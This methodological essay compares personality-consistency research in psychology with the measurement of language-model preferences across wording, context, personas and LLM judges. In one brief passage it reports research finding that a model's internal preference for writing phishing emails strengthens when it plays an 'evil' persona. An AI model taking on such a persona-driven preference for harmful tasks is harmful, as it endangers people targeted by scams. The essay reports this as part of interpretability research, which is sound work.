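Mischel illustrates what averaging leaves out with two people who are equally aggressive overall, one toward people with less power and the other toward people with more. Suppose Ben responds aggressively to 60 percent of teasing by other children and 10 percent of warnings from adults, while Clara responds aggressively to 10 percent of the teasing and 60 percent of the warnings. Both have an average rate of 35 percent. In a week with ten of each, that average still gives the expected number of outbursts for each child, which is seven.

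That average correctly predicts how many outbursts to expect in another week of the same kind, which is all a camp director needs to plan for them. But it is wrong for both children when another child is about to tease them. It gives Ben and Clara each a 35 percent chance of an outburst, but the true chance is 60 percent for Ben and 10 percent for Clara.

The average also fails to predict behavior if the mixture of situations changes. In a week with 16 teasings and only four warnings, we would expect ten outbursts from Ben and four from Clara, although their old averages were identical. The same problem would arise with a language model that chooses one way in a chat and another way inside a news article. Epstein's claim that averages predict other averages very well holds if both cover a similar mixture of situations. The same condition applies to Fleeson's view that the person side of the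 debate is right about long-run trends.

Mischel and Shoda are right that a profile can predict behavior in a specific situation, where the average may mislead. But a profile needs more data. After a week with ten teasings and ten warnings, an estimate of Ben's response to teasing would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 9 for his overall average. If we divided teasing further by who did it and where, each estimate would rest on even fewer encounters. The profile also helps with a new situation, such as a warning from an older child, only if we know whether Ben will take it as teasing or as a warning.

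## What does it mean to treat a trait as a distribution of states?

To build an if-then profile, a researcher has to sort situations into kinds before counting anything. Fleeson skipped that step and sampled ordinary moments of people's lives, whatever they were doing. He kept the full record of how each person behaved, which he calls a density distribution. It shows how often someone is at each level of a state, such as barely, moderately or very extraverted.

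Suppose Dana and Eli each rate how extraverted they are acting 35 times in a week, on a scale from 1 to 7. Dana marks 4 every time. Eli marks 2 ten times, 4 fifteen times and 6 ten times. Both average 4, so anyone who kept only the averages would treat them as equally extraverted. On Fleeson's account their distributions differ, since Eli's ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 and Dana's don't vary.

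### From momentary ratings to a distribution

In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality*, Fleeson (2001) reported three studies of everyday life, each lasting two to three weeks. As Fleeson later described the procedure, participants use a handheld device several times a day to rate their current behavior on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. These are versions of the Big Five, the broad traits most personality psychologists work with. Other researchers often measure neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, and replace intellect with openness.

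Fleeson then counts how often each participant marked each level, which gives one distribution per person for each trait. He describes each distribution by its mean, its spread (the standard deviation) and its shape, including skew (how much longer one tail is than the other) and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). He then divides each person's record into equal periods, such as two weeks, calculates these figures for each period and correlates the figures from different periods across participants.

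Over a few weeks, the typical participant acted at nearly every level of every trait, and varied more around their own average than participants' averages differed from one another. Fleeson found that behavior varied about as much as happiness and distress, which people usually think of as passing states.

Gori, Dewey and colleagues (2022), in *How Stable, Really?*, found something similar in two college students, "Bob" and "Alice". Handheld computers prompted them to rate their own traits and emotions about twice an hour for roughly a week. On a 100-point scale, Bob's trait ratings had an average standard deviation of 12.8 points, compared with 9.3 for his emotions. Alice's figures were 14.4 and 13.2. Two students can't show what is typical, and each emotion score combined nine or ten adjectives, which may have averaged out some of the fluctuation in emotion.

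Fleeson's participants nevertheless had very stable means, which correlated at about .9 from one week to another. Differences between people in spread were also stable, so participants who varied a lot in one part of the study tended to vary a lot in the other. The same was true of skew and kurtosis.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares the differences between people with the variation within them. If V_B is the variance of people's long-run averages and V_W is the typical variance of one person's ratings around their own average, then

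ICC = V_B / (V_B + V_W)

The ICC is the single-occasion r from the Spearman–Brown formula, with V_B in place of V_T and V_W in place of V_e. An ICC below .50 means that the typical person varies more from one occasion to the next than people differ from one another.

At an ICC of .20, for example, weekly averages of 35 ratings (five a day) should correlate at .90. Large momentary variation and very stable weekly means therefore don't need separate explanations. The stability of the spread is the more novel finding, because the formula doesn't predict it.

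Published ICCs differ widely. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier values of .18 to .33 for Big Five states. In its own study of everyday life, 1,596 German-speaking adults submitted 72,211 reports in up to five waves about five months apart, and the ICCs ranged from .48 for extraversion to .58 for agreeableness. The researchers rightly call the variation within people substantial, but for agreeableness it was smaller than the variation between people, the reverse of Fleeson's pattern.

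Lindner, Aschwanden and colleagues (2021), in *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, followed 136 people in Switzerland aged 60 to 91 for ten days. Twice a day the participants rated how well phrases such as "anxious and easily upset" described them over the past two hours. The researchers call these ratings experiences. Every evening the participants also went through a list of 50 specific behaviors, such as going out to socialize, and checked the ones they had shown that day. In the table, stability means the correlation between the two halves of the study:

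| Trait | Experiences: ICC | Stability of mean | Stability of spread | Behaviors: ICC | Stability of mean | Stability of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | .67 | .96 | .69 | .31 | .43 | .29 |
| Extraversion | .63 | .95 | .82 | .34 | .64 | .34 |
| Openness | .54 | .93 | .67 | .55 | .83 | .24 |
| Agreeableness (behaviors: disagreeableness) | .55 | .91 | .54 | .32 | .44 | .24 |
| Conscientiousness | .67 | .96 | .69 | .46 | .74 | .33 |

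Every ICC for experiences is above .50, so these older adults differed from one another more than the typical participant varied across occasions. Most ICCs for behaviors are below .50. Lindner and colleagues warn that this contrast may come partly from the questions, because the adjectives were general and the listed behaviors were narrow. Someone asked whether they have been "calm and relaxed" can answer partly from their general view of themselves, which is harder when the question is whether they went out that day.

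An ICC also depends on who takes part in the study. If a study recruits people who are very different from one another, V_B rises and so does the ICC, even if nobody's behavior becomes any steadier. So no single figure measures how consistent people are, and Fleeson's claim that each person's behavior varies more than people differ from one another holds for some samples and measures but not others.

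The average experiences were about as stable as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. With ten ratings in each half, the formula gives correlations between .92 and .95, and the actual ones ranged from .91 to .96. The behaviors fit less well. With five evenings in each half, the formula gives about .70 for neurotic and disagreeable behaviors, but the actual correlations were .43 and .44. One possible reason is that bad days come in runs, which averaging within one half of the study can't cancel. Disagreeable behaviors also averaged fewer than one a day, so a few bad days could change someone's mean considerably.

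The spreads were less stable than the means throughout, partly because a spread is hard to estimate from few observations. For n independent, normally distributed ratings, the standard error of the standard deviation is roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)) of the true value, or 24 percent with ten ratings and 35 percent with five. The low correlations for the spread of behaviors, between .24 and .34, are therefore weak evidence that older people lack a characteristic amount of variation, and a longer study might find one.

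### Do questionnaires predict the distribution?

Most psychologists measure traits with a questionnaire that people fill in once. In 2009 Fleeson and Gallagher combined fifteen experience-sampling studies, which collect repeated reports from daily life, to find out how well such questionnaires predict people's states. Lindner and colleagues report correlations of .18 to .56 between questionnaire scores and average states in this meta-analysis and another study. According to Gori and colleagues, Fleeson and Gallagher found that questionnaires also predicted behavior well at randomly chosen moments.

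A questionnaire's correlation with a single state can be meaningful and still quite low. Suppose the questionnaire correlates at .50 with an average that has a reliability of .90, and the ICC is .20. The questionnaire's expected correlation with a single state is then .50 × √(.20/.90), or .24. This is within the range of Mischel's "personality coefficient", although the correlation with the average is about twice as high.

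Even with the higher figures, the questionnaire and the average may not measure the same thing. *Is a Trait Really the Mean of States?* reports correlations of .39 to .64 between them, too low to treat the two as equivalent, and finds that they also differ in what they predict. Measurement error may explain some of this. The questionnaire may also capture how people see themselves, including memories and ambitions that a few weeks of ratings would miss.

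Older adults' average openness in daily experience, for example, had a stability of .93 but correlated at −.16 with openness on a questionnaire, which was not significantly different from zero. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the two instruments asked about different sides of openness. The questionnaire mostly covered thinking, whereas the daily items asked about being "open to new experiences, complex" or "conventional, uncreative". The questionnaire also measured openness rather unreliably in this sample. Whichever explanation is right, the high stability did not show that the average measured the same thing as the questionnaire.

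### Does the stability come from the person?

Someone who acts sociably in both weeks of a diary study may be a sociable person, or may just have had lunch with the same friends both weeks. Averages from daily life can't show which explanation is right, because people's circumstances are often as stable as their habits.

In *Trait enactments as density distributions*, Fleeson and Law (2015) used a laboratory study to test whether people's average behavior is stable only because they keep returning to familiar company. They had 97 people attend 20 hour-long sessions each, while 183 observers rated how they behaved. The researchers controlled the situations, so participants could not seek out familiar company. The features of each person's distribution of behavior were still highly consistent, with correlations of about .80. Fleeson and Law concluded that the people themselves were responsible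 for the consistency.

This is good evidence against explaining stable averages by the situations people encounter, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Epstein and Mischel. In the equation X = T + S + e, a participant who is unusually talkative in laboratories has a high S there, and that S recurs in every session. The high S belongs to the person, as Fleeson and Law's conclusion requires, but it may not carry over to the person's workplace or home.

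Most of the variation in the observers' ratings was also within people. This helps to answer a doubt about diary studies, which rely on self-reports. Participants might have behaved much the same all day while their impressions of themselves fluctuated, but those impressions can't explain variation in other people's ratings. Some of the variation in the observers' ratings must have come from their own errors, since a careless rating counts as a change in the person rated.

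The laboratory half of Bauditz and colleagues' research supports the same conclusion. For six weeks, 186 students met weekly on Zoom in small groups of strangers and followed a standard schedule of discussions. The ICCs ranged from .29 for extraversion to .56 for agreeableness, so each person varied considerably even though the researchers had standardized much of the situation. However, participants gave half of the ratings just before a session, after arriving from different activities, and measuring each trait with only two items adds some random error.

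### Is the spread a real difference between people?

The claim that people have a characteristic spread runs into a problem with rating scales. Someone whose average is near the end of a scale has little room to vary on one side. For a scale from a to b and a mean of m, the largest possible standard deviation is

√((m − a)(b − m))

On a scale from 1 to 7, someone with a mean of 4 can have a standard deviation of up to 3, which happens if they mark only 1s and 7s in equal numbers. The maximum is about 2.2 with a mean of 2, and about 1.1 with a mean of 1.2. A person who seldom feels distressed will therefore look emotionally steady almost automatically.

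If someone chooses the first of two options with probability p, the standard deviation of their choices is √(p(1 − p)), so the spread adds no information beyond p. This also applies to the pairwise choices that researchers give to language models.

Anvari, Rensing and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*, explain how this limit can mislead. Most people report little negative emotion, so their means cluster near the bottom of the scale. People with somewhat higher means have more room to vary, so distress and variability can appear related even if no psychological process links them. When researchers adjust the spread for the mean, the correlation between spread and well-being becomes much smaller.

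The older adults' experiences fit this account fairly well. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average for neurotic experiences was 1.12, close to the bottom, and people with higher neuroticism on the questionnaire varied more (r = .25). The average for agreeable experiences was 4.87, toward the top, and more agreeable people varied less (r = −.25). Extraversion and openness had averages near the middle, and the corresponding correlations were only .10 and −.03. But the limit can't explain why more agreeable people also varied less in their open experiences (r = −.23), since their average openness was about the same as other people's.

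Another criticism concerns response style, a person's habits in using a rating scale. Some people favor the endpoints and others stay near the middle, whatever the question. Baird and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate things that should have nothing to do with their own variability, including their telephone numbers and characters from *The Simpsons*. People whose ratings of these things varied more also tended to vary more when rating their own personality and emotions.

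Anvari and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that this shows a response style. First, the different measures of the supposed style did not agree well. Variability in ratings of cartoon characters and variability in ratings of neutral objects correlated at .47 in one study, but at only .02 to .39 in others. Second, people with variable personalities may really see more variety in the world around them. Baird and colleagues had tried to rule out this second possibility by having participants in the same city rate the weather for two weeks. Variability in those ratings correlated with variability in personality and emotion at only .08 to .22, but it hardly rained during the study, so there was little variation in rain to rate.

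In a seven-day test, Anvari and colleagues had 399 participants rate visual features of images. Only one of ten correlations with variability in emotion or personality was significant, which gives little support to response style as an explanation. A participant's habits with a rating scale also can't affect the ratings made by Fleeson and Law's observers.

The objection about the mean is harder to dismiss. Anvari and colleagues also confirmed that the adjusted spread agrees poorly with people's own descriptions of how variable they are. Either people judge their own variability badly, or the two methods measure different things. Researchers who report a spread should therefore adjust it for the mean and shouldn't assume it matches what people mean by "moody" or "unpredictable". Fleeson left open whether high variability is a sign of flexibility, incoherent reactions or neither.

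### Whole Trait Theory

A distribution describes how someone behaves but doesn't explain why. In *Whole trait theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) therefore divide a trait into two separate parts. The descriptive part is the density distribution, and the explanatory part consists of the social-cognitive mechanisms that produce it, such as how a person interprets situations and which goals they pursue. Fleeson and Jayawickreme ask researchers to identify these mechanisms.

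In his 2001 research, Fleeson found that the spread in extraversion partly reflected how strongly people reacted to relevant cues, which in his study were the time of day and the number of other people present. For example, suppose the number of people around Eli varies with a standard deviation of 2, and his extraversion rises by half a point for each additional person. This reaction alone contributes a variance of (0.5 × 2)², or 1. If everything else also contributes a variance of 1, the standard deviation of his extraversion is about 1.4. If his extraversion rose by only a tenth of a point per person, the standard deviation would be about 1.0.

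The spread in this example depends on Eli's circumstances as well as on how he reacts to them. If he moved to a remote farm and saw the same two people all day, his distribution would become narrower, even though he would react to company exactly as before. Fleeson and Law's laboratory test is useful partly because it limits such differences in circumstances.

Bauditz and colleagues tried to separate the situations people encounter (contact) from how people interpret them (construal). In the same traffic jam, one commuter may feel trapped while another calmly listens to music. The researchers measured 40 links between how people saw a situation and how they were acting or feeling, both in everyday life and in standardized Zoom sessions that held contact nearly constant. For example, people who saw a situation as more positive than they usually did also tended to rate themselves as more extraverted.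 The sizes of the links in the two settings correlated at .89. Because the links barely changed when contact was nearly constant, the researchers regard construal as the main cause of the links.

Most of the links were small, and the evidence doesn't establish their causal direction. Participants rated themselves and the situation at the same time, so a good mood could make someone both feel sociable and see the situation as positive. Bauditz and colleagues note that in earlier research, several such links shrank or disappeared once researchers accounted for mood.

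Some links also changed direction depending on the activity. When people saw a situation as involving more duty than usual, they rated themselves as less conscientious if they were relaxing, but more conscientious if they were working or handling other responsibilities. An average over all activities could hide both relationships. Researchers therefore cannot explain the distribution without information about situations, which it does not include.

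### What the distribution adds to Epstein's average

Epstein and Fleeson agree about the mean but treat the variation around it differently. Epstein collected more observations so that the variation would mostly cancel out. Fleeson treats the size of that variation as a fact about the person, which more observations make clearer. A month of ratings gives better estimates of both Eli's mean and his spread.

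Knowing the distribution improves some predictions. If next week resembles the last, Eli will act very extraverted, at level 6, on about ten of 35 occasions, and Dana won't do so at all. No one could predict this difference from their averages, which are identical. It would matter to someone choosing between them for a job that requires an occasional lively speech, even if both were equally sociable over the year.

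Epstein was still partly right to describe the variation as error. Lindner and colleagues estimated how reliably their questions measured changes within a person. For experiences, reliability ranged from .52 for conscientiousness to .84 for openness, where 1 means no measurement error. By that estimate, almost half of the apparent change in conscientious experiences was noise from the questions. A raw standard deviation includes this noise along with real changes in behavior, so it overstates how much a person varies.

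The distribution shares the weakness Mischel saw in the average, because it doesn't record which behavior went with which situation. If we score each of Ben's and Clara's responses at camp only as aggressive or not, their distributions are identical, although Ben is aggressive mostly when teased and Clara mostly when warned.

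## What are the occasions, situations and individuals when the subject is a language model?

The human studies all observed a group of people in several situations, on repeated occasions. To apply that design to a language model, a researcher has to decide what counts as an occasion, a situation and an individual. No choice matches the human case exactly, and the same answers can look stable under one choice and unstable under another.

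### What a tester can vary

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model prefers trains or planes for a trip of 400 miles. Between one call to the model and the next, the researcher can change any of these:

| Change | What stays the same | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| New sample | The whole prompt | None |
| Option order | The wording and both options | A ballot with the candidates in another order |
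| Paraphrase | The task and both options | The same survey question in other words |
| Topic | The format of the question | Another question on the same test |
| Deployment context | The choice itself | A seminar instead of a party |

People who answer a question twice may remember their first answer. A model doesn't see its earlier answers unless the tester puts them in the prompt, so its samples are independent in a way that Epstein's diary days probably were not. But each diary day brought new company and new moods, whereas a new sample changes only the random draw. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a study of cultural values in the AI system JEV, reports an intraclass correlation of .997 over 30 calls and therefore doesn't count repeated calls as independent observations.

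A figure that high may be weak evidence of the model's preferences. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that resampling one prompt measures only the noise added by the sampling software. If the wording fully determines the answer, the reliability over repeated samples is 1.000, even when another wording would reverse the answer. Software can also create false agreement. While collecting data for *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that 99.8 percent of the repeat requests had returned a stored copy of an earlier response.

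A pair of options has only two orders, so a tester can run both and leave no uncertainty about order. Averaging over the two cancels any pull toward the first option, but also hides that pull. A model that always picks whichever option comes first will choose trains half the time, just like a model that picks at random.

The difficulty with paraphrases is deciding what counts as one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires rewordings to keep the task, the inserted content and the answer format the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, differences among four such wordings accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses were cut off. Including that wording and marking those responses wrong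 would have raised the share due to wording to 70 percent.

The topic matters if the researcher wants to measure a broader preference, such as whether the model favors low-carbon options in general. The choice between trains and planes is then one test item among many, as is the choice between buses and taxis. For people, an average over topics can leave out most of what is stable in their answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyzes survey answers from people who were asked the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Their stable leanings on particular questions varied about 8.5 times as much as their overall leanings.

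Deployment context is the closest match to Mischel's situations. Trhlik and colleagues added one line before the question to announce a task, such as writing a news article, and another after the options to tell the model to reason within that task. Naming a task changes the tone, audience and point of view at once, much as moving from a party to a seminar does. When given the question without a task, the models reasoned in a formal, essay-like style and hedged more than in any other condition. The bare question is therefore a situation too, and a tester who uses only bare questions has observed the model in just one situation.

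### Who is the individual?

In a diary study, each participant is one individual, but a language model has several candidates for the individual. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews candidates for the entity that would have a mind, if any does. One is the model itself, defined by its weights, which are numbers set during training. Others are the hardware that runs the model, a single conversation with it, and a persona, which is a character with fairly stable values and traits that the model acts out. The hardware is a poor candidate because one chip may process many conversations at once and one conversation may move between servers.

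Even a tester with no interest in minds has to choose what counts as the individual. Suppose one model answers the train question under 20 system prompts, the standing instructions a company places before each conversation. If the individual is the set of weights, the system prompts are situations, and differences between the answers count against stability. If the individual is the model together with its system prompt, the same answers come from 20 individuals, and the differences between them are what a trait is supposed to capture.

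Many researchers treat the persona as the individual. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), for example, tests whether the personas played by one DeepSeek model have consistent and distinguishable personalities. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered as each persona three times. On average over 15 outcomes, 82.5 percent of the variance came from stable differences between personas and 17.5 percent from repeating the call. That is an intraclass correlation of .825 for personas, higher than any in the diary studies described earlier, but if the individual is GPT-5-mini, the same result means that its answers varied mostly with the persona it was told to play.

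The comparison with diaries also favors the personas, because they answered identical prompts while the diarists rated different moments. People look much less stable when their surroundings change. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) compared three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, taken from different communities. Differences between users accounted for only about 27 percent of the variance in 26 psychological scores. A language model estimated the scores from the text, so some of the remaining variance is measurement error.

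In a fairer comparison on Reddit data, *Personas Are Not People* found that fixed personas behaved almost the same in every situation, varying much less than real people did. A persona's description stays the same across situations and may not include how the person reacts to each one. If it doesn't, the model has to make up a reaction that would suit anyone with the same description, and the persona's if-then profile mostly reflects the model playing it.

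If each conversation counts as a separate individual and every test question starts a new conversation, 200 questions produce only one observation of each of 200 individuals, which can't show whether any one of them is stable. To measure stability, the tester would have to ask several questions within each conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones.

Some evidence from models' internal activity supports measuring preferences separately for each persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how much a model favors a task. In the default assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. The pattern became strong for phishing when the model played an "evil" persona.

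What counts as the individual should depend on the purpose of the test. A travel company that always uses one system prompt can treat the model with that prompt as the individual. Someone who wants to say what the model prefers in general needs to vary the system prompt and count the resulting differences as variation within one individual.

Comparing individuals also requires a varied group, and models may be too alike. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with human experts, perhaps because they had learned from similar text. That similarity lowers the reliability coefficient, as it does in diary studies. A researcher with only one model can avoid this problem by reporting its average rating with a standard error, which needs no comparison group.

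### Generalizability theory

The Spearman–Brown formula puts everything that moves a score away from a person's stable level into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out at length in 1972, splits that error by source. Each source that a researcher samples, such as essay topics or raters, is called a facet.

Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980*, quote Cronbach's description of what is being measured as "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". Cronbach called this the "universe score" rather than the "true score" because researchers may accept different sets of observations, and a person has a different universe score for each set.

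The analysis starts with a generalizability study, which estimates the amount of variance from each source, called its variance component. A decision study then uses these components to project how precise a new design would be.

Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module, works through an invented writing test. The variance of the students' universe scores is .25. Some students do better on one essay topic and some on another, which adds a variance of .15. Raters disagree about which students are better, which adds .04, and everything else adds .12. For a test with three topics and two raters, we divide each error component by the number of conditions it averages over:

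.15/3 + .04/2 + .12/6 = .09

The generalizability coefficient, which serves as a reliability coefficient, is .25/(.25 + .09), or .74. With one topic, it could not exceed .25/(.25 + .15), or .63, even with unlimited raters, because adding raters does not reduce the .15.

These calculations are about ranking the students, so they leave out anything that affects every student equally. If we want to know how well one student writes, the difficulty of the topics and the strictness of the raters also matter, and in Brennan's example they raise the error variance from .09 to .12. Similarly, the statement that a model favors trains by half a point describes one model rather than ranking several, so its standard error has to include shifts that affect every model equally.

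The researcher also has to decide which variance to treat as signal. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, treats differences between prompts as signal, so its coefficient is high when different prompts consistently produce different results. A researcher testing whether a preference stays the same when the prompt is reworded would have to count those differences as error.

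### Two hundred calls, used differently

Suppose the model rates its preference on a scale from −2 (strongly for planes) to +2 (strongly for trains). Its average rating varies between deployment contexts with a variance of .04, and between paraphrases within a context with a variance of .02. Repeated samples on one prompt have a variance of .20. (Choices scored 0 or 1 couldn't produce these invented figures, because their total variance can't exceed .25.)

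The researcher picks n_c contexts at random, writes n_p paraphrases for each and draws n_s samples per paraphrase. The error variance of the overall average is then

.04/n_c + .02/(n_c × n_p) + .20/(n_c × n_p × n_s)

and the standard error is its square root. Each of these designs uses 200 calls:

| Contexts | Paraphrases per context | Samples per paraphrase | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | .25 |
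| 1 | 10 | 20 | .21 |
| 1 | 200 | 1 | .20 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | .08 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | .07 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | .04 |

On a single call, sampling adds five times as much variance as context, but every design divides the sampling variance by 200 and the context variance only by the number of contexts. In one context, going from 10 paraphrases to 200 hardly improves the estimate, but using ten contexts with one paraphrase each cuts the standard error from about .21 to about .08.

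A researcher who collects ratings in only one context can't tell how much the average would change in another. If the researcher used ten paraphrases in that context and treated the 200 ratings as independent, they would calculate a standard error of about .03, roughly a sixth of the correct figure.

The accuracy of the projections depends on the estimated variance components, which Shavelson and Webb call the "Achilles heel" of the theory. If context averages are normally distributed, the standard error of the context variance estimated from five contexts would be at least 70 percent of the true value. New contexts also take more work than new samples, because someone has to write each one and check that it poses the same choice.

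### A fixed list or a wider population

The formula assumes that the contexts are a random sample from a larger population, which isn't always appropriate. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, explain the alternative with studies that record brain responses to mistakes on three laboratory tasks. Researchers who care only about those three tasks can treat them as fixed. If the tasks stand for all tasks of that kind, the researchers should treat them as random, and differences between tasks then add to the error.

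If the travel company uses the model only to write news articles, news is a fixed context and the .04 drops out of the formula. With ten paraphrases and 20 samples of each, the standard error is then about .05 instead of .21, but the same 200 ratings support a claim only about news articles.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction for tests of ability. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do across the wider population of similar questions. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, explains that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions. Two models may therefore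 differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

For preferences, we can likewise distinguish a model's average over 100 particular prompts from its average over the population they came from. Sampling each prompt a thousand times would measure the first average almost exactly, but the second would still be uncertain because the estimate depends on which 100 prompts the researcher picked. Deciding what belongs in that population is a separate problem.

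The NIST researchers also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83 percent on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Their results on the table task were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but varied more between questions, than on the fallacy task. Similarly, a model that picks trains 70 percent of the time might pick them at that rate under every wording, or it might always pick them under 70 percent of the wordings and never under the rest. Sampling each wording only once would not distinguish these two cases.

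### Why more data may not help

Messing applied generalizability theory to a safety benchmark called AILuminate, where a language model acts as a judge and decides whether another model's response is safe. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models. Each figure below is a share of the variance of the benchmark's average score:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which judges were on the panel | 43.8% |
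| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions, on average | Under 0.5% |

The choice of judges therefore mattered far more than the wording. With any one judge left out, the three judge-related sources still made up 68 to 83 percent of the variance.

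Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49 percent but required nine times as many judgments. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5 percent and required 120 times as many judgments as the original design. In this application and one on political ideology, naive standard errors, which ignore the judges and the wording, were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones.

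Wording may still matter in tests of preferences. Messing varied the instructions to the judges, not the questions put to the models they judged, and although wording had a small effect on average, it had a larger effect that differed between judges. A forced choice between trains and planes needs no judge, so it is more like the MMLU test, where differences between questions made up about 80 percent of the variance. Because the variance components differ so much between applications, Messing recommends estimating them with a small pilot study before choosing a design.

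Anand's September 2026 paper, which analyzed 350,000 judgments, shows how these components limit a test. Anand treated each of 14 models with each of three prompt configurations as a separate system and had nine judges score the systems' responses from 0 to 5. Let V_s be the variance of the systems' overall scores and V_sj the variance due to judges favoring different systems. With one judge, the generalizability coefficient approaches

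V_s / (V_s + V_sj)

as the number of items grows. Adding items can't raise it any further, because V_sj is divided by the number of judges and not by the number of items.

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this ceiling was .60 with all nine judges and .798 when Anand kept only the six current models. With those six judges, the ceilings for the other three item sets were between .829 and .929, so one good judge can be enough, depending on the test. When judges chose the better of two responses, they agreed much more closely and the ceiling reached .986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second.

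The same algebra applies to a preference test that compares several models in one context. V_s becomes the variance of the models' average preferences over all contexts, and V_sj becomes the variance that arises because context shifts some models more than others. Adding paraphrases in that one context cannot remove this second variance, just as adding items cannot remove disagreement between judges. The correlation between classroom and dormitory in the conscientiousness example had a ceiling for the same reason. Pairwise choices don't solve this problem, since Trhlik and colleagues used them and still found large shifts between contexts.

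When two judges disagree about the same response, averaging their scores usually makes sense because both are trying to assess the same thing. But a model that recommends trains in a school essay and planes in a business memo may be responding consistently to a real difference between the tasks. Averaging across those contexts would hide that difference, just as Ben's and Clara's equal averages hid theirs.

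## How far do a model's measured preferences move with wording and context?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious case for stable preferences in language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

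### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

A utility is a number for how strongly a chooser favors an outcome. To get utilities from choices, Mazeika and colleagues used a statistical model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. It gives every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². Each time an outcome comes up, the chooser draws a fresh utility for it from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and then picks whichever outcome drew the higher number. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

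P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1 and a variance of .36, and a new umbrella has a mean of 0 and a variance of .64. The difference in means is 1 and the variances add up to 1, so the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or 84 percent of the time.

To fit the model, a computer runs this calculation backward, searching for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to test, so the researchers started with a random selection. They then kept adding pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far.

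A model's choices are coherent if a single set of utilities, fitted to some of them, can predict the others. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions grew more accurate as models became more capable. They also looked for cycles, where a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 percent. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices between the three pairs form cycles.

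The fitted mean μ corresponds to Epstein's stable level, and σ² covers all other variation. If a model answers differently on a second call, or after the options change places, the fit treats the difference as random, though it is sometimes systematic. When GPT-4o had no clear favorite, it often answered "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Averaging over the two orders turns these habits into something close to a tie, which is probably the right result because a habit of answering "A" doesn't reflect a preference between the options themselves.

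Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed with the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the question after long, unrelated software-engineering logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, and changing the temperature hardly affected them (r above .99).

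### What an exchange rate means

The most quoted result concerns human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives with the curve U = a ln(N) + b, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A rate like that can reflect a strong national bias, or a slight one in a model that barely responds to the number of lives, and we can't tell which without knowing a. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a, so a rate of 10 requires a gap between the two b's of 2.3 times a. Suppose the two variances add up to 1. With a = 1, GPT-4o would have to choose the Japanese life over the American one in 99 percent of one-for-one comparisons. With a = 0.1, it would only have to do so in 59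 percent, but it would also choose two lives over one in the same country only 53 percent of the time.

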